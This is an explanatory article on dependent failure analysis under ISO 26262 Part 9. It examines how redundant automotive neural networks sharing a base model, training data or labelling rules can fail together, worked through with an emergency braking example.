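# Dependent failure analysis for AI systems that share a model or training data

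## What dependent failures are and why redundancy relies on ruling them out

Dependent failure analysis is a safety engineering method for checking whether components that should back each other up could fail at the same time, or whether the failure of one could cause another to fail. Engineers need it for systems that use redundancy, in which two or more components can each do the same safety task so that one still works when another does not. Redundancy can make a system much safer, but it adds almost no safety when the components fail together.

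Part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the international standard known as ISO 26262, sets the requirements for dependent failure analysis in cars. The standard adapts an older one for industrial electronics and usually deals with sensors, circuits and conventional programs. Some components in a modern car, however, are neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples. If two networks learned from the same examples, or are altered copies of one original, it is much less clear that either can back up the other.

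### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives separate meanings to "fault", "error" and "failure", which are near synonyms in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which a component stops delivering correct service. An error is the part of the component's internal state that is wrong and may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

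Suppose a program divides by a car's speed without checking for zero. That line of code is a fault, which stays dormant while the car is moving. When the speed reaches zero, the fault becomes active and produces an error, a meaningless number in memory. The error has no further effect if the program overwrites the number before using it, but if the program sends the number to the brakes, the component has failed.

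The chain then repeats one level up. According to ISO's guidelines in Part 10 of the standard, a component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it. Redundancy is meant to break the chain at this point, so that this fault doesn't cause the car itself to fail.

Whether redundancy works depends a good deal on the kind of failure it has to stop. A random hardware failure has a physical cause, such as a cracked solder joint or a worn contact. Nobody can predict when a given joint will crack, but failures across many joints follow a probability distribution, so engineers can predict the rate reasonably well. A systematic failure has a deterministic cause in development, manufacturing or maintenance, typically a mistake in the design or specification. ISO classifies all software faults and some hardware faults as systematic.

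Duplicating a circuit board protects well against cracked joints, because two joints seldom crack in the same hour, but a duplicate program contains the same mistakes as the original and so protects poorly against them. Avižienis and colleagues give a rule for channels, which are components or chains of components that do the same safety task in parallel. Channels of identical design are enough to protect against physical faults, assuming hardware components fail independently. Channels need separate designs to protect against a design mistake that the same input reliably triggers. The exception is bugs that depend on a rare combination of timing and internal state, where going back a step and trying again is usually enough.

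A program with a deterministic bug fails every time it receives the input that triggers the bug. A failure rate of "once in 1,000 demands" therefore describes how often that input occurs. Two channels that contain the same bug and watch the same road will tend to receive that input, and fail, at the same moment.

### Common causes and cascades

*ISO 26262 Definitions*, a list of the standard's terms from the engineering-software company Ansys, defines failures as dependent when the probability that they occur together, or one after another, is not the product of their separate probabilities. (The list departs from the 2018 wording in places.) This definition does not specify what makes the failures dependent. Part 1 of the standard, its vocabulary, distinguishes two mechanisms, common cause failure and cascading failure. Three small cases show the difference.

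If two computers run on one power supply and the supply fails, both stop. This is a common cause failure, in which two or more components fail as the direct result of a single event or root cause.

Two computers with separate power supplies may still share a data line. If one malfunctions and floods the line with meaningless messages, which engineers call babbling, the other cannot get its own messages through and misses a deadline, even though it has no fault of its own. This is a cascading failure, in which the failure of one component makes another fail.

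In the last case, the two computers run copies of the same buggy program but share no supply or data line. Both receive an unusual input that triggers the bug, and both give the same wrong answer. This is also a common cause failure, because ISO's definition allows the root cause to be inside all of the affected components as well as outside them.

A rough test for telling the mechanisms apart is to imagine that the first computer had been unplugged before the failure. If it was the babbling computer, the other one would have worked. If both ran the same buggy program, the other would still have failed on the unusual input, and if they shared a power supply that died, the other would still have stopped. The mechanisms therefore need different remedies. A second power supply does not prevent babbling, and a limit on how many messages a computer may send does not fix a bug. The mechanisms can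 also combine. If the babbling computer silences two others, its failure is the common cause of theirs.

ISO also defines common mode failure as a common cause failure in which the components fail in the same manner. In one of its examples, a system compares two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state when they differ by 5 °C or more. This detects drift in one sensor, but not when both drift the same way and stay within 5 °C of each other. Any safety mechanism that relies on detecting disagreement has this weakness, and two copies of a buggy program are the extreme case because they agree exactly.

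### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose that a safety function has two channels, that either one alone is enough to keep people safe, and that each fails once in 1,000 demands. A demand is an occasion on which the function has to act. If the channels are independent, the probability that both fail on the same demand is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Suppose two redundant channels each fail on one demand in 1,000. The probability that both fail on the same demand depends on how often the second fails when the first has failed. Assuming independence means assuming that the first failure carries no information about the second, so the second still fails on one in 1,000 of those demands, and both fail on one demand in a million. If the channels always fail together, the probability is 1/1,000, and the second channel has added cost and weight but no safety.

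Even a small departure from independence can make double failures much more common. Suppose each of two channels fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures were independent, both channels would fail together once in a million demands. But if 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that affects both, that cause alone produces a double failure once in 100,000 demands, which is ten times as often.

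Multiplying the channels' failure rates is tempting because it avoids an impractical amount of testing. A few thousand trials are enough to estimate roughly whether a channel fails once in 1,000 demands, but engineers would need millions to observe a rate of once in a million directly. Multiplying the rates of two such channels gives the same one-in-a-million figure on paper. The final claim therefore rests almost entirely on the assumption that the channels fail independently, which engineers do not check when they test each channel by itself.

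The effect of redundancy also depends on which way the channels fail. Part 10 of ISO 26262 describes an airbag with two independent accelerometers, mounted along different axes, and two independent firing circuits. The airbag deploys only if both circuits close. This guards against deployment without a crash, since both circuits would have to close wrongly at once, but it also means that either circuit can block a needed deployment. If each circuit independently fails to close in one of every 1,000 crashes, the airbag stays shut in about two of every 1,000. By contrast, an emergency brake that acts when *either* of two channels detects an obstacle seldom misses an obstacle if the channels are independent, but it brakes unnecessarily more often than a single-channel brake would.

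Nuclear engineers have long seen the assumption of independent failures prove wrong. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, concludes from operating records and risk studies of commercial plants that common cause failures contribute significantly to safety systems being unavailable. It adds that this is unsurprising, because such failures can defeat the redundancy that designers built in.

### What a learned component is

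A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote for each case. Nobody knows how to write such rules for tasks like finding pedestrians in a camera image, so engineers train a neural network on examples instead.

The examples are the training data. Each one pairs an input, such as a photograph of a street, with a label that gives the correct answer, such as a box that a human annotator drew around each person in the photograph. The network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are usually fixed by the time the network goes into a product. During training, a program runs the network on an example, compares the output with the label, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this with the next example. The weights hold what the network has learned, so anyone who copies them copies the network, including its mistakes.

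Training a large network from scratch is expensive, so engineers often start with a base model, a network already trained on a very large and general collection of data. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for the task at hand. Many specialised networks can be built from one base model, and each may keep much of what the base model learned.

A network of this kind can output that the road is empty when there is a person on it, even though the processor works, the code has no bugs, and the weights in memory are the ones that training produced. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) explains how by adapting the chain from fault to failure. Limitations in the training data or the network's design leave the trained model with an insufficiency, which stays hidden until a certain kind of input, called a triggering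 condition, exposes it. The model then gives an erroneous output, which can lead to a hazard if nothing downstream compensates.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists several causes of such limitations. The training data may have gaps, and learning favours common situations over rare ones. An annotator may have omitted or misplaced a bounding box. The network may also have learned an accidental regularity, as when a system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. These problems all arise because the data serves as a specification. A requirement like "detect a pedestrian in the road" doesn't define who counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and how well hidden, so the examples determine these details, even if nobody considered them. No collection of examples can cover every possible input, so the specification is always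 incomplete.

An insufficiency of this sort behaves much like a systematic fault, in that it is present in every copy and appears whenever the triggering input occurs. But ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and excludes what it calls nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has malfunctioned. Burton assigns shortcomings of the trained model to a different standard, ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies, meaning shortcomings of specification or performance that cause harm although nothing has broken. Both standards are therefore relevant to whether two networks fail together.

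### An emergency braking system with three networks

An example is a car whose automatic emergency brake uses a forward camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses. One network turns each camera image into a list of road users and their positions, and another produces the same kind of list from the lidar measurements. The car brakes if either of these two channels reports something in its path. A third network, the run-time monitor, takes in the camera image and both lists and slows the car if it rates the lists as unreliable. A person in the road is in danger only if both channels miss them and the monitor raises no alarm. If each of the three networks fails on one in 1,000 occasions when a person is in the road, and the failures are independent, the whole system fails on one in a billion.

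Separate teams developed the camera and lidar networks, but both trained on the same recorded drives, which annotators had labelled under one set of rules. The camera team started from a base model, and the monitor's engineers fine-tuned the monitor from the same one.

Some of the separation in this design is real. Darkness can blind a camera but leaves a lidar largely unaffected, and a programming slip by one team is unlikely to recur in the other team's code. Ansys' list, however, gives "independence" two meanings: the absence of dependent failures that could violate a safety requirement, and the organisational separation of the people doing the work. The teams plainly satisfy the second, but that does not establish the first. Similarly, emergency diesel generators in nuclear plants come from several manufacturers, yet the NRC observes that redundant components of significantly different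 design will still probably share their environment and maintenance practices. The different designs in the braking system still share the recorded drives and the labelling rules.

Suppose the labelling rules told annotators to skip any person who is more than half hidden. Neither team wrote that rule into its software, but both networks learned from thousands of examples in which such people were left unlabelled. When a child steps out from between two parked cars, the camera and lidar both detect her head and shoulders, but both networks may leave her off the list, as they were trained to do.

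The monitor may or may not catch this. The National Academies point out that networks tend to represent only the aspects of an image that their training task required, and that a network can miss something new if it differs from familiar things in some other way. If the base model never learned to represent some feature of a scene, the camera network and the monitor may both be unable to represent it, or fine-tuning may have fixed this in one of them. Knowing that they share a base model isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

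These are reasons to suspect that the three components could fail together, but they don't establish how probable that is. The designers need to show that joint failures are rare enough to meet the safety requirement, not that they never happen, since even independent components sometimes fail together by chance. Multiplying the components' failure probabilities cannot show this, because the calculation assumes independence, which is in doubt. What else would justify the claim that joint failures are rare enough?

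## How ISO 26262 Part 9 analyses dependent failures

Under ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018), engineers justify the claim that components won't fail together mainly by argument. They list every place where the design relies on this claim and look for anything that could make the components fail together. For each cause they find, they either explain why it isn't credible or change the design.

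Four clauses of Part 9 contain the method. Clause 5 covers splitting a safety requirement between components, and clause 6 covers components of different safety levels inside one system. Clause 7 covers dependent failures and is only about three pages long. Clause 8 covers the general safety analyses that provide much of the input for clause 7.

An electric car with no neural networks shows how the clauses fit together. A control program reads the accelerator pedal and sets the motor's torque, or turning force. A checking program on a second processor calculates how much torque the pedal position justifies, and cuts power to the motor if the actual torque is higher. The car should accelerate unintentionally only if both programs fail.

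### Splitting a safety requirement

Engineers begin by listing the hazards and giving each one an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least strict) to D (strictest). *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that the level represents the rigour developers must apply, such as which testing techniques they use and which documents they write. The level is not a failure rate. Hazards too mild for any level get the label QM, for "quality management", because a company's ordinary quality process is enough for them.

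A hazard's ASIL depends on how badly people could be hurt (S1 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (E1 to E4), and how hard it would be for those involved to avoid the harm (C1 to C3). In the table in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), the hazard is ASIL D if the three digits add up to ten, C if they add up to nine, B for eight, and A for seven, while any lower total gives no ASIL. ASIL D therefore requires the worst rating on all three scales, which is plausible for a car that accelerates by itself in traffic.

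For each hazard, the engineers write a safety goal, here "the car must not accelerate unless the driver asks it to", and derive more detailed requirements from it. Each requirement inherits the level of the goal it serves. A requirement that serves several goals takes the highest of their levels, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes. Inheritance alone would therefore spread ASIL D to almost everything that can affect the motor.

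Engineers avoid this through ASIL decomposition, which clause 5 covers. They replace one requirement with two redundant requirements, usually at lower levels, and assign them to two sufficiently independent components. Each component must be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself. The checking program meets this condition only if it can prevent unwanted acceleration however badly the control program behaves.

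ISO permits three splits of an ASIL D requirement:

- one component at ASIL C and one at ASIL A
- two components at ASIL B
- one component at ASIL D and one at QM

An ASIL C requirement can be split into B and A, or C and QM. An ASIL B requirement can be split into A and A, or B and QM, and an ASIL A requirement into A and QM. If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the two new levels always add up to the old one. The sum is only a memory aid, because ASILs describe rigour and nothing guarantees that two components at ASIL B are together as safe as one at ASIL D.

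Engineers write the original level in brackets, as in "ASIL B(D)", because some requirements stay the same after the split. They must still integrate and test the combined components to ASIL D, and the numerical targets for random hardware failures don't change.

Decomposition is popular for practical reasons. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists three situations that call for it: a component is too complex to meet a high ASIL, meeting that ASIL would cost too much, or the component's developers did not follow ISO 26262 at all. Decomposition may also be the only option, since *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) found no other method in the standard for lowering a component's ASIL once the hazard analysis is complete.

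Developers can save effort by using two ASIL B components to meet an ASIL D requirement, but only if the components are independent. If one cause can make both fail, nothing developed to ASIL D would prevent that cause from leading to an accident.

### Why a second copy earns no credit

Running the control program on both processors would be the cheapest way to get two channels, but both copies would contain the same mistakes.

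Under Clause 5, engineers who duplicate a device or a program may lower the ASIL only if an analysis of dependent failures shows either that the copies are sufficiently independent or that any common cause would leave the car in a safe state. Engineers can seldom show sufficient independence for systematic failures of identical software.

The safe-state option is more useful in some cars than in others. If a common cause stops both programs in the electric car and the motor loses power, the driver can usually coast to the side of the road. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* points out that the standard was written mainly for functions like this, which can safely be switched off. An automated vehicle has to keep driving after a fault, so its designers can't always dismiss a common cause just because it shuts everything down.

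Different software is the usual alternative to copies. Part 6 of the standard, on software development, lists "independent parallel redundancy" in a table of ways to handle errors, and *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reproduces a note that this can be done with dissimilar software in each path. In the edition these reviews of machine learning examined, ISO made no recommendation for or against the technique at ASIL A and B, recommended it at C and highly recommended it at D. This advice assumes that dissimilar programs fail on different occasions, an empirical claim that can't be settled from a design document.

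### Components with different levels in one system

Clause 6 would apply if the checking program, at ASIL D, shared its processor with a QM program for the cabin's mood lighting. If the lighting program wrote to the wrong part of memory, it could disable the checker.

By default, developers treat every component in such a group according to the highest level present, so even the lighting program would need ASIL D. They can avoid this by showing freedom from interference, which means no failure of the lighting program can cascade into the checker and violate a safety requirement. Typical evidence is hardware that blocks writes to another program's memory, a limit on the processor time each program can use, and checks on the messages the programs exchange.

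Freedom from interference is a weaker property than independence, and engineers often confuse the two. The safety consultancy exida wrote *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms* to clarify the difference. Freedom from interference concerns only cascading failures, as Embitel's *How Important is Dependent Failure Analysis in ISO 26262* also stresses. If a power cut stops both the lighting program and the checker, neither has interfered with the other. Decomposition requires independence, which also rules out common cause failures, so a design can satisfy clause 6 and still not qualify for decomposition under clause 5.

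### The analysis step by step

Under Clause 7, engineers look for any single event or cause that could invalidate independence or freedom from interference where the design needs either property.

Analysts start by listing the places where the design needs independence or freedom from interference. In the electric car, the split between the control program and the checker needs independence, and the shared processor needs freedom from interference. A component and the safety mechanism that supervises it usually belong on the list too, even when no requirement has been split between them, because a checker that fails together with the program it checks gives no protection.

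For each pair, the engineers look for dependent failure initiators, which are root causes that could make several components fail, such as a drop in the supply voltage. They also look for the coupling factor, the characteristic or relationship through which that cause affects more than one component, such as a power supply that both processors use. The distinction is useful because engineers can fix either one. A better regulator makes the voltage drop less likely, while a second supply removes the coupling, so a drop affects only one processor.

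Next, they judge whether each potential dependent failure is plausible, meaning that a reasonably foreseeable cause would make both components fail and violate a safety requirement. They have to consider the situations and modes in which the car operates. A complete loss of power might be harmless in the electric car, since the motor stops too, but a partial drop in power could be worse if it corrupts both calculations and leaves the motor running.

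This judgement causes much argument in practice. *Qualifying Dependent Failure Analysis Within ISO26262* (2018) describes deciding which dependent failures to consider as one of the main challenges in safety analysis, with many discussions about their potential impact. Two competent teams could disagree about whether a cause is foreseeable, and the standard offers no calculation to settle the question.

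For every plausible dependent failure, the engineers then add a measure that prevents the root cause, weakens the coupling factor, or controls the effects. For the voltage drop, the measure could be a better regulator, a separate supply, or a circuit that detects low voltage and shuts the motor off before the processors start to miscalculate.

Finally, they verify that the measures work and haven't introduced new dependencies. For example, the low-voltage circuit cannot help if it draws power from the failing supply. Reviewers also check the written analysis. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electronics industry association, lists review reports on the dependent failure analysis of the software architecture as part of the evidence for a safety assessment, and warns that verbal assurances are not enough.

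### Annex C and its classes of coupling factor

Annex C sorts coupling factors into seven classes, which help engineers know where to look for "anything that could make both fail". The electric car could have an example of each.

| Class of coupling factor | Example in the electric car |
|---|---|
| Shared resources | One voltage regulator feeds both processors, and its output drops far enough to corrupt both calculations. |
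| Shared information inputs | Both programs read the same pedal sensor, which sticks in the half-pressed position. |
| Insufficient environmental immunity | Both processors sit in one housing, and heat or radio interference disturbs them together. |
| Systematic coupling | Both teams work from one specification, which gives the wrong torque limit for reverse gear. |
| Components of identical type | Both processors are the same model and have the same design flaw. |
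| Communication | The control program sends a corrupted torque value to the checker, which relies on it. |
| Unintended interface | A signal in one processor's wiring induces a false signal in the other's, although the design shows no connection. |

Most of these classes chiefly produce common cause failures. Communication and unintended interfaces are typical routes for cascades.

The pedal sensor shows why the distinction between the classes matters. Even if the engineers gave the two programs separate processors, power supplies and housings, and had different teams write them in different languages, both programs would still use the false pedal position and compute the same wrong torque. Separating the programs doesn't correct the input they share, so the usual remedy is a second pedal sensor.

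ISO added Annex C in the 2018 edition of Part 9 and listed additional guidance on dependent failure analysis among that year's main changes. The 2011 edition, ISO (2011), already had a clause on dependent failures but no such framework. The annex is informative, which means that it offers guidance and contains no requirements. Engineers can meet clause 7 with a different list, and working through all seven classes doesn't prove that the analysis is complete.

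Companies and projects turn the classes into more detailed checklists. Eclipse S-CORE's *DFA failure initiators*, from an open-source project for vehicle software, starts with shared resources and tells users to extend the list whenever they need another initiator. It also defines a trustworthy safety message as one that has not been corrupted, repeated, lost, delayed, disguised as coming from another sender, or delivered to the wrong address. The more general classes, particularly systematic coupling, are harder to break down into concrete failures like these, because a shared misunderstanding does not appear on a wiring diagram.

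### Common causes in a fault tree

The search in clause 7 draws on the safety analyses in clause 8, which can be inductive or deductive. An inductive analysis, such as failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), starts from a possible fault and traces its effects. A deductive analysis starts from a harmful event and traces its causes. The main deductive method is fault tree analysis, which the German automotive industry association VDA (2025) lists in its guide to risk analysis.

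A fault tree is a diagram with the harmful event at the top. Below it, AND gates join events that must all happen to cause the event above, and OR gates join events that can each cause it alone. In the electric car, the top event is unwanted acceleration, and an AND gate below it joins "control program fails" and "checker fails". Under each of those, an OR gate joins the ways that program could fail, including a voltage drop.

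Suppose, with unrealistically high numbers for simplicity, that on any journey each program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing for reasons of its own, and that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a voltage drop that makes both fail. An analyst who draws the voltage drop under each program as though there were two separate supplies gets roughly

(1/1,000 + 1/10,000)² ≈ 1.2 in a million.

But there is only one supply. Marking the voltage drop as the same event in both branches changes the calculation, because the top event happens if the voltage drops *or* if both programs fail for their own reasons:

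1/10,000 + (1/1,000)² ≈ 101 in a million.

The correct tree gives a probability more than 80 times as high, although every component is as reliable as before. Analysts also search the tree for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the top event. The voltage drop is a cut set by itself, so the analyst can see without any arithmetic that the second processor offers no protection from it.

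Software tools can insert common causes of this kind into a fault tree. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) describes a tool in which a user defines a common cause, such as debris from a burst aircraft engine, and specifies which faults it triggers and whether they occur simultaneously or as a cascade. The tool then generates a fault tree and computes the probability of the top event, treating all other faults as independent. Any such calculation omits common causes that nobody thought of, which makes the result look better than it should.

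### Why most of the analysis has no numbers

Fault trees can produce probabilities, but Part 9 sets no numerical target for dependent failures and gives no formula for them. The standard's numerical targets are for random hardware failures. For an ASIL D safety goal, Part 5 gives a target of less than one violation caused by such failures in 100 million hours of operation. The standard has no equivalent target for systematic failures. The engineering company Tudoor writes in *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods* that the analysis of systematic failures under ISO 26262 does not cover how probable they are.

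This is reasonable because many dependent failures come from mistakes that are either present in a design or absent from it. If both teams worked from a specification with the wrong torque limit for reverse gear, engineers couldn't calculate a failure rate for the mistake without knowing about it, and once they knew, they would correct it. Joint failures are also rare and depend on details of a particular design, so records from other cars may not apply. Some industries nonetheless use a rough estimate called the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures assumed to also affect its redundant counterparts.

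Clause 5 requires "sufficient" independence but gives no measurement for deciding what is sufficient. In effect, independence is sufficient once the engineers have found every plausible dependent failure, dealt with each one, and convinced a reviewer. This is reasonable for power supplies and wiring, where a competent engineer can trace most of the connections on a diagram, but it is a weaker guarantee where the coupling is hard to see.

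According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, the standard's hardware rules treat a combination of three or more independent faults as a safe fault, which needs no further safety measures. The rules set no failure rate or other quantitative criterion for this. The paper proposes that wrong outputs from three or more redundant machine-learning components could also count as a safe fault if the components work independently. It also calls for the components to have different designs and sufficiently independent hosts. If the components are dependent, the proposal would treat a single likely event as three unlikely ones and exempt it from further measures.

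### What Part 11 adds for computer chips

Chips make dependent failures harder to rule out, because components that look separate on a diagram may be a fraction of a millimetre apart on the same piece of silicon. Part 11 of the standard deals with this problem, but it is informative only, and ISO notes that other interpretations of the requirements are possible.

Part 11 gives more specific lists of initiators and a workflow for going through them. Some initiators are faults in something two circuits share, such as a clock, a reset signal or a power supply. Others are single physical events that affect neighbouring circuits, such as a short circuit or local overheating. Part 11 also covers environmental conditions and systematic causes, including mistakes in development and manufacturing.

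In dual-core lockstep, a common chip design, two processor cores run the same program at nearly the same time while a comparator checks that their outputs match. This catches a random fault in one core quickly. But the cores may share a clock tree, the branching network that distributes timing pulses across the chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *Dependent Failure Analysis for Safety Critical IP and SoCs* gives a fault there as an example of a dependent failure. Both cores would produce the same wrong output, so the comparator would not detect the error.

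Designers often place the two cores apart and run one a few clock cycles behind the other, so that a brief disturbance affects them at different points in the program and produces different errors. They may also add a separate circuit to monitor the clock. These measures don't protect against a systematic error that affects both cores, which the same article lists as another dependent failure.

### Failures outside the standard's scope

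ISO 26262 excludes nominal performance, so the analysis in Part 9 covers a braking system whose power supply fails but not one whose fault-free sensors have too short a range.

The emergency braking system with camera and lidar networks can have joint failures that fall under ISO 26262 and others that fall under ISO 21448. If both networks load their weights from one memory chip, and damage to the chip corrupts both sets, the joint failure is a malfunction caused by a shared resource, which Clause 7 covers. If the weights are intact but the labelling rules lead both networks to overlook a half-hidden child, the child is in the same danger, but the joint failure is a functional insufficiency, which ISO 21448 covers.

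The difference matters in practice because the usual remedies work less well on performance insufficiencies than on faults. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that engineers can often mitigate common causes of software and hardware faults with technical measures. It argues that they can often reduce the influence of common factors on performance insufficiencies, for example by using sensors that work on different principles, but can't entirely eliminate it. A radar and a camera share few components, but they still observe the same road in the same weather.

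### The revision of ISO 26262

The 2018 edition is still in force, though ISO marked it for revision on July 8, 2024. According to ISO, the comment period on a second working draft of Part 9 closed on March 3, 2026. The page for *AUE/32/1*, the responsible committee at the British standards body BSI, lists October 14, 2026 as the start of public comment on the new Part 9. ISO lists the same date for the start of a 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes. That ballot would end in early January 2027.

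ISO has not announced a specific change to the analysis of dependent failures. The scope of the working draft lists the same four subjects as the 2018 edition: decomposition, coexistence, dependent failures and safety analyses. It also still excludes nominal performance. Clause 7 and Annex C may still change in the third edition even if the scope does not. But unless ISO changes the scope before publication, Part 9 will still not cover cases where two fault-free networks fail to detect the same child.

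## Applying the Part 9 analysis to components that share a model or data

Engineers can still try to apply the steps of Clause 7 to fault-free networks. For the emergency braking system, with its camera network, lidar network and monitor, they can start every step but run into a different difficulty at each one.

Engineers first list the places where the design needs independence. In the braking system, all three networks need it. But in practice, engineers build this list largely from ASIL requirements, and a perception network may not have an ASIL. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception system misclassifies an unsuitable road as suitable, drivers may let go where they need to steer. The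 ISO 26262 hazard analysis rated this QM because the driver remains responsible for the car, but the ISO 21448 analysis found that it could cause severe injuries. The researchers propose using diverse sensing methods to confirm that the car is on a permitted road. This works only if the methods fail on different occasions, so the design relies on independence that engineers would have no reason to check for under the QM rating.

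Next, the engineers look for a root cause and a coupling factor for each pair. For the camera and lidar networks, the root cause is the rule that annotators should skip people who are more than half hidden, and the coupling factor is that both teams trained on the resulting labels. The camera network and the monitor are harder to analyse. Their common base model is an obvious coupling factor, but the root cause would be something the base model never learned, and nobody knows what that is.

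This makes it hard to judge whether the joint failure is plausible, because a plausible failure needs a reasonably foreseeable cause. A strict reader could dismiss the base model because nobody can name a specific cause, while a cautious reader could reject any two networks with a common ancestor. Clause 7 gives no way to decide between these readings.

Finally, the engineers choose a measure and verify that it works. They might change the labelling rule, retrain both networks and test them again. But if annotators labelled the test set under the old rule, the half-hidden child has no label there either. A retrained network's detection of her would count as a false alarm, while the old network's failure to detect her would not count as an error, so the improved system would get a worse test result.

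### What learned components can share

The table lists nine things that learned components can share and gives an example of a possible failure in the braking system for each. Some examples add details to the system.

| Shared item | Why failures coincide | Example in the braking system | Would a document review reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | Both copies do the same calculation, so they make the same mistake on the same input. | The designers add a backup camera with a copy of the camera network. Both copies take a person in a bulky costume for a bush. | Yes. Anyone can check whether two files match. |
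| Base model | Fine-tuning may leave gaps in what the base model learned. | The camera network misses a person in dark clothing at dusk, and the monitor raises no alarm. | It would reveal the common base model if suppliers name it, but not the gap. |
| Training examples | Both networks learn the same accidental regularities. | People in the recorded drives nearly always cross at junctions, so both networks discount a person on a motorway. | It would reveal the common data, but probably not the regularity. |
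| Labels and labelling rules | Both networks learn the same mistakes as correct answers. | Both networks leave the half-hidden child off their lists. | Often, if the mistake is in the written rules. It would not reveal an annotator's slips. |
| Data gaps | Neither network has learned from the situation, even if their data sets differ. | Nobody recorded a wheelchair user crossing in snow, and both networks miss one. | Seldom. Documents usually describe what a data set contains. |
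| Architecture and training method | Networks of similar design tend to find the same inputs hard. | Both networks reduce their input to a coarse grid to save time, and a distant child fills too little of either grid. | It would reveal the common design, but not which inputs are hard. |
| Simulator or test set | Both teams fix the failures that the tests expose and keep the ones that the tests can't expose. | The simulator's pedestrians all walk upright, so neither team discovers that its network misses a crouching child. | It would reveal the common simulator. A reviewer would have to notice what it lacks. |
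| Written definition of the task and operating conditions | Everyone who records, labels or tests repeats the same omission. | The definition of "road user" covers people who stand, walk or ride, but not someone lying in the road. | Possibly. The omission is in a document, but a reviewer has to think of the missing case. |
| Update pipeline | One bad release reaches several networks, or one filter deprives them all of the same data. | Cars upload only the scenes in which they braked, so scenes that both channels missed never reach either team. | It would reveal the common pipeline. A reviewer would have to work out what the filter discards. |

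For most rows of the table, documents can show that the components share something, but not what will go wrong as a result. A reviewer who knows that two networks share a training set still doesn't know which people both networks will miss. By contrast, when two processors share a voltage regulator, the reviewer needs to know little else, because an electrical engineer can work out what happens when the regulator fails. Data gaps are even harder to identify from documents, because two datasets can have the same gap even if the teams truthfully report that they have no data in common.

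Buying the components from different companies removes fewer of these causes than it might seem. A different vendor brings a different training procedure and perhaps a different base model, but vendors typically train on overlapping public data. IEEE 1012, a standard for independent checking of systems and software, requires the checking organisation to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Two companies could meet all three conditions and still license the same model. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) examines a similar problem in security, where AI models write software, defend it and test it for flaws. Ghanem argues that companies that license the same model would have the same blind spots, but calls it a hypothesis that models in all three roles fail together, because nobody has yet measured this directly.

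The rows also rest on different kinds of evidence. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) measured correlations between models for the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler. For models trained on the same data set, they compared errors on the same inputs, which is what matters for redundancy. For models fine-tuned from the same base model, they compared average performance on separate tasks. A correlation in average performance might only mean that a better base model improves every model built on it, so it wouldn't establish that the camera network and the monitor miss the same person.

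The rows also group the components differently. The camera network shares the recorded drives with the lidar network and the base model with the monitor. Nuclear engineers call a set of components with a common coupling factor a common cause component group. According to *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), traditional techniques can run into problems when engineers form a separate group for each coupling factor. The paper's method adds up a contribution from every group a component belongs to. An analyst who puts each component in only one group would have to ignore either the drives or the base model.

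Clause 7 depends on five assumptions: that components have clear boundaries, and that engineers can name the components' faults, use a checklist to find the root causes, remove or control a coupling factor, and judge how much dependence remains. All five are harder to justify for learned components, some more than others.

### Whether components have clear boundaries

To compare two components, engineers have to know where each one ends. The camera network and the monitor both contain altered copies of the base model's weights. Fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the network, so engineers cannot examine the inherited part separately. Some fine-tuning methods leave the old weights untouched and add a small number of new ones, which makes the inherited part easy to find, but the network's behaviour still depends on both the old and new weights.

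This objection is less serious because engineers can draw the boundary further out. Burton treats the training data, the architecture, the trained model and any processing of its outputs as one system when assuring safety. With boundaries like these, the camera and lidar networks overlap because both include the recorded drives. The overlap is awkward to show on a block diagram, where the boxes are supposed to be separate, but the analysis is meant to find overlaps. Wider boundaries also give engineers more items to analyse, many of which belong to suppliers.

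### Whether engineers can name the faults

An engineer can identify the wrong torque limit for reverse gear in the electric car. When a network fails to detect a child, however, usually no single weight is wrong, and correcting the network requires retraining it.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* concludes that failure analysis is no different for a learned component than for a conventional program, so the standard's existing recommendations apply. It argues that faults specific to machine learning occur in places engineers can name (the structure of the network, the learning algorithm and the training set), and that they cause an ordinary kind of failure, an incorrect output for some input.

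That may be true for a component on its own, but it isn't enough for redundancy. An analyst studying one network can record "misses a pedestrian" as the failure and trace its effects, but with two networks the analyst also needs to know *which* pedestrians each one misses, because both could have this failure and never miss the same person. Burton's chain from training data to insufficiency to triggering condition helps when engineers already know of a limitation in the data, but he also notes that their analysis of causes suffers when they can't explain a model's results.

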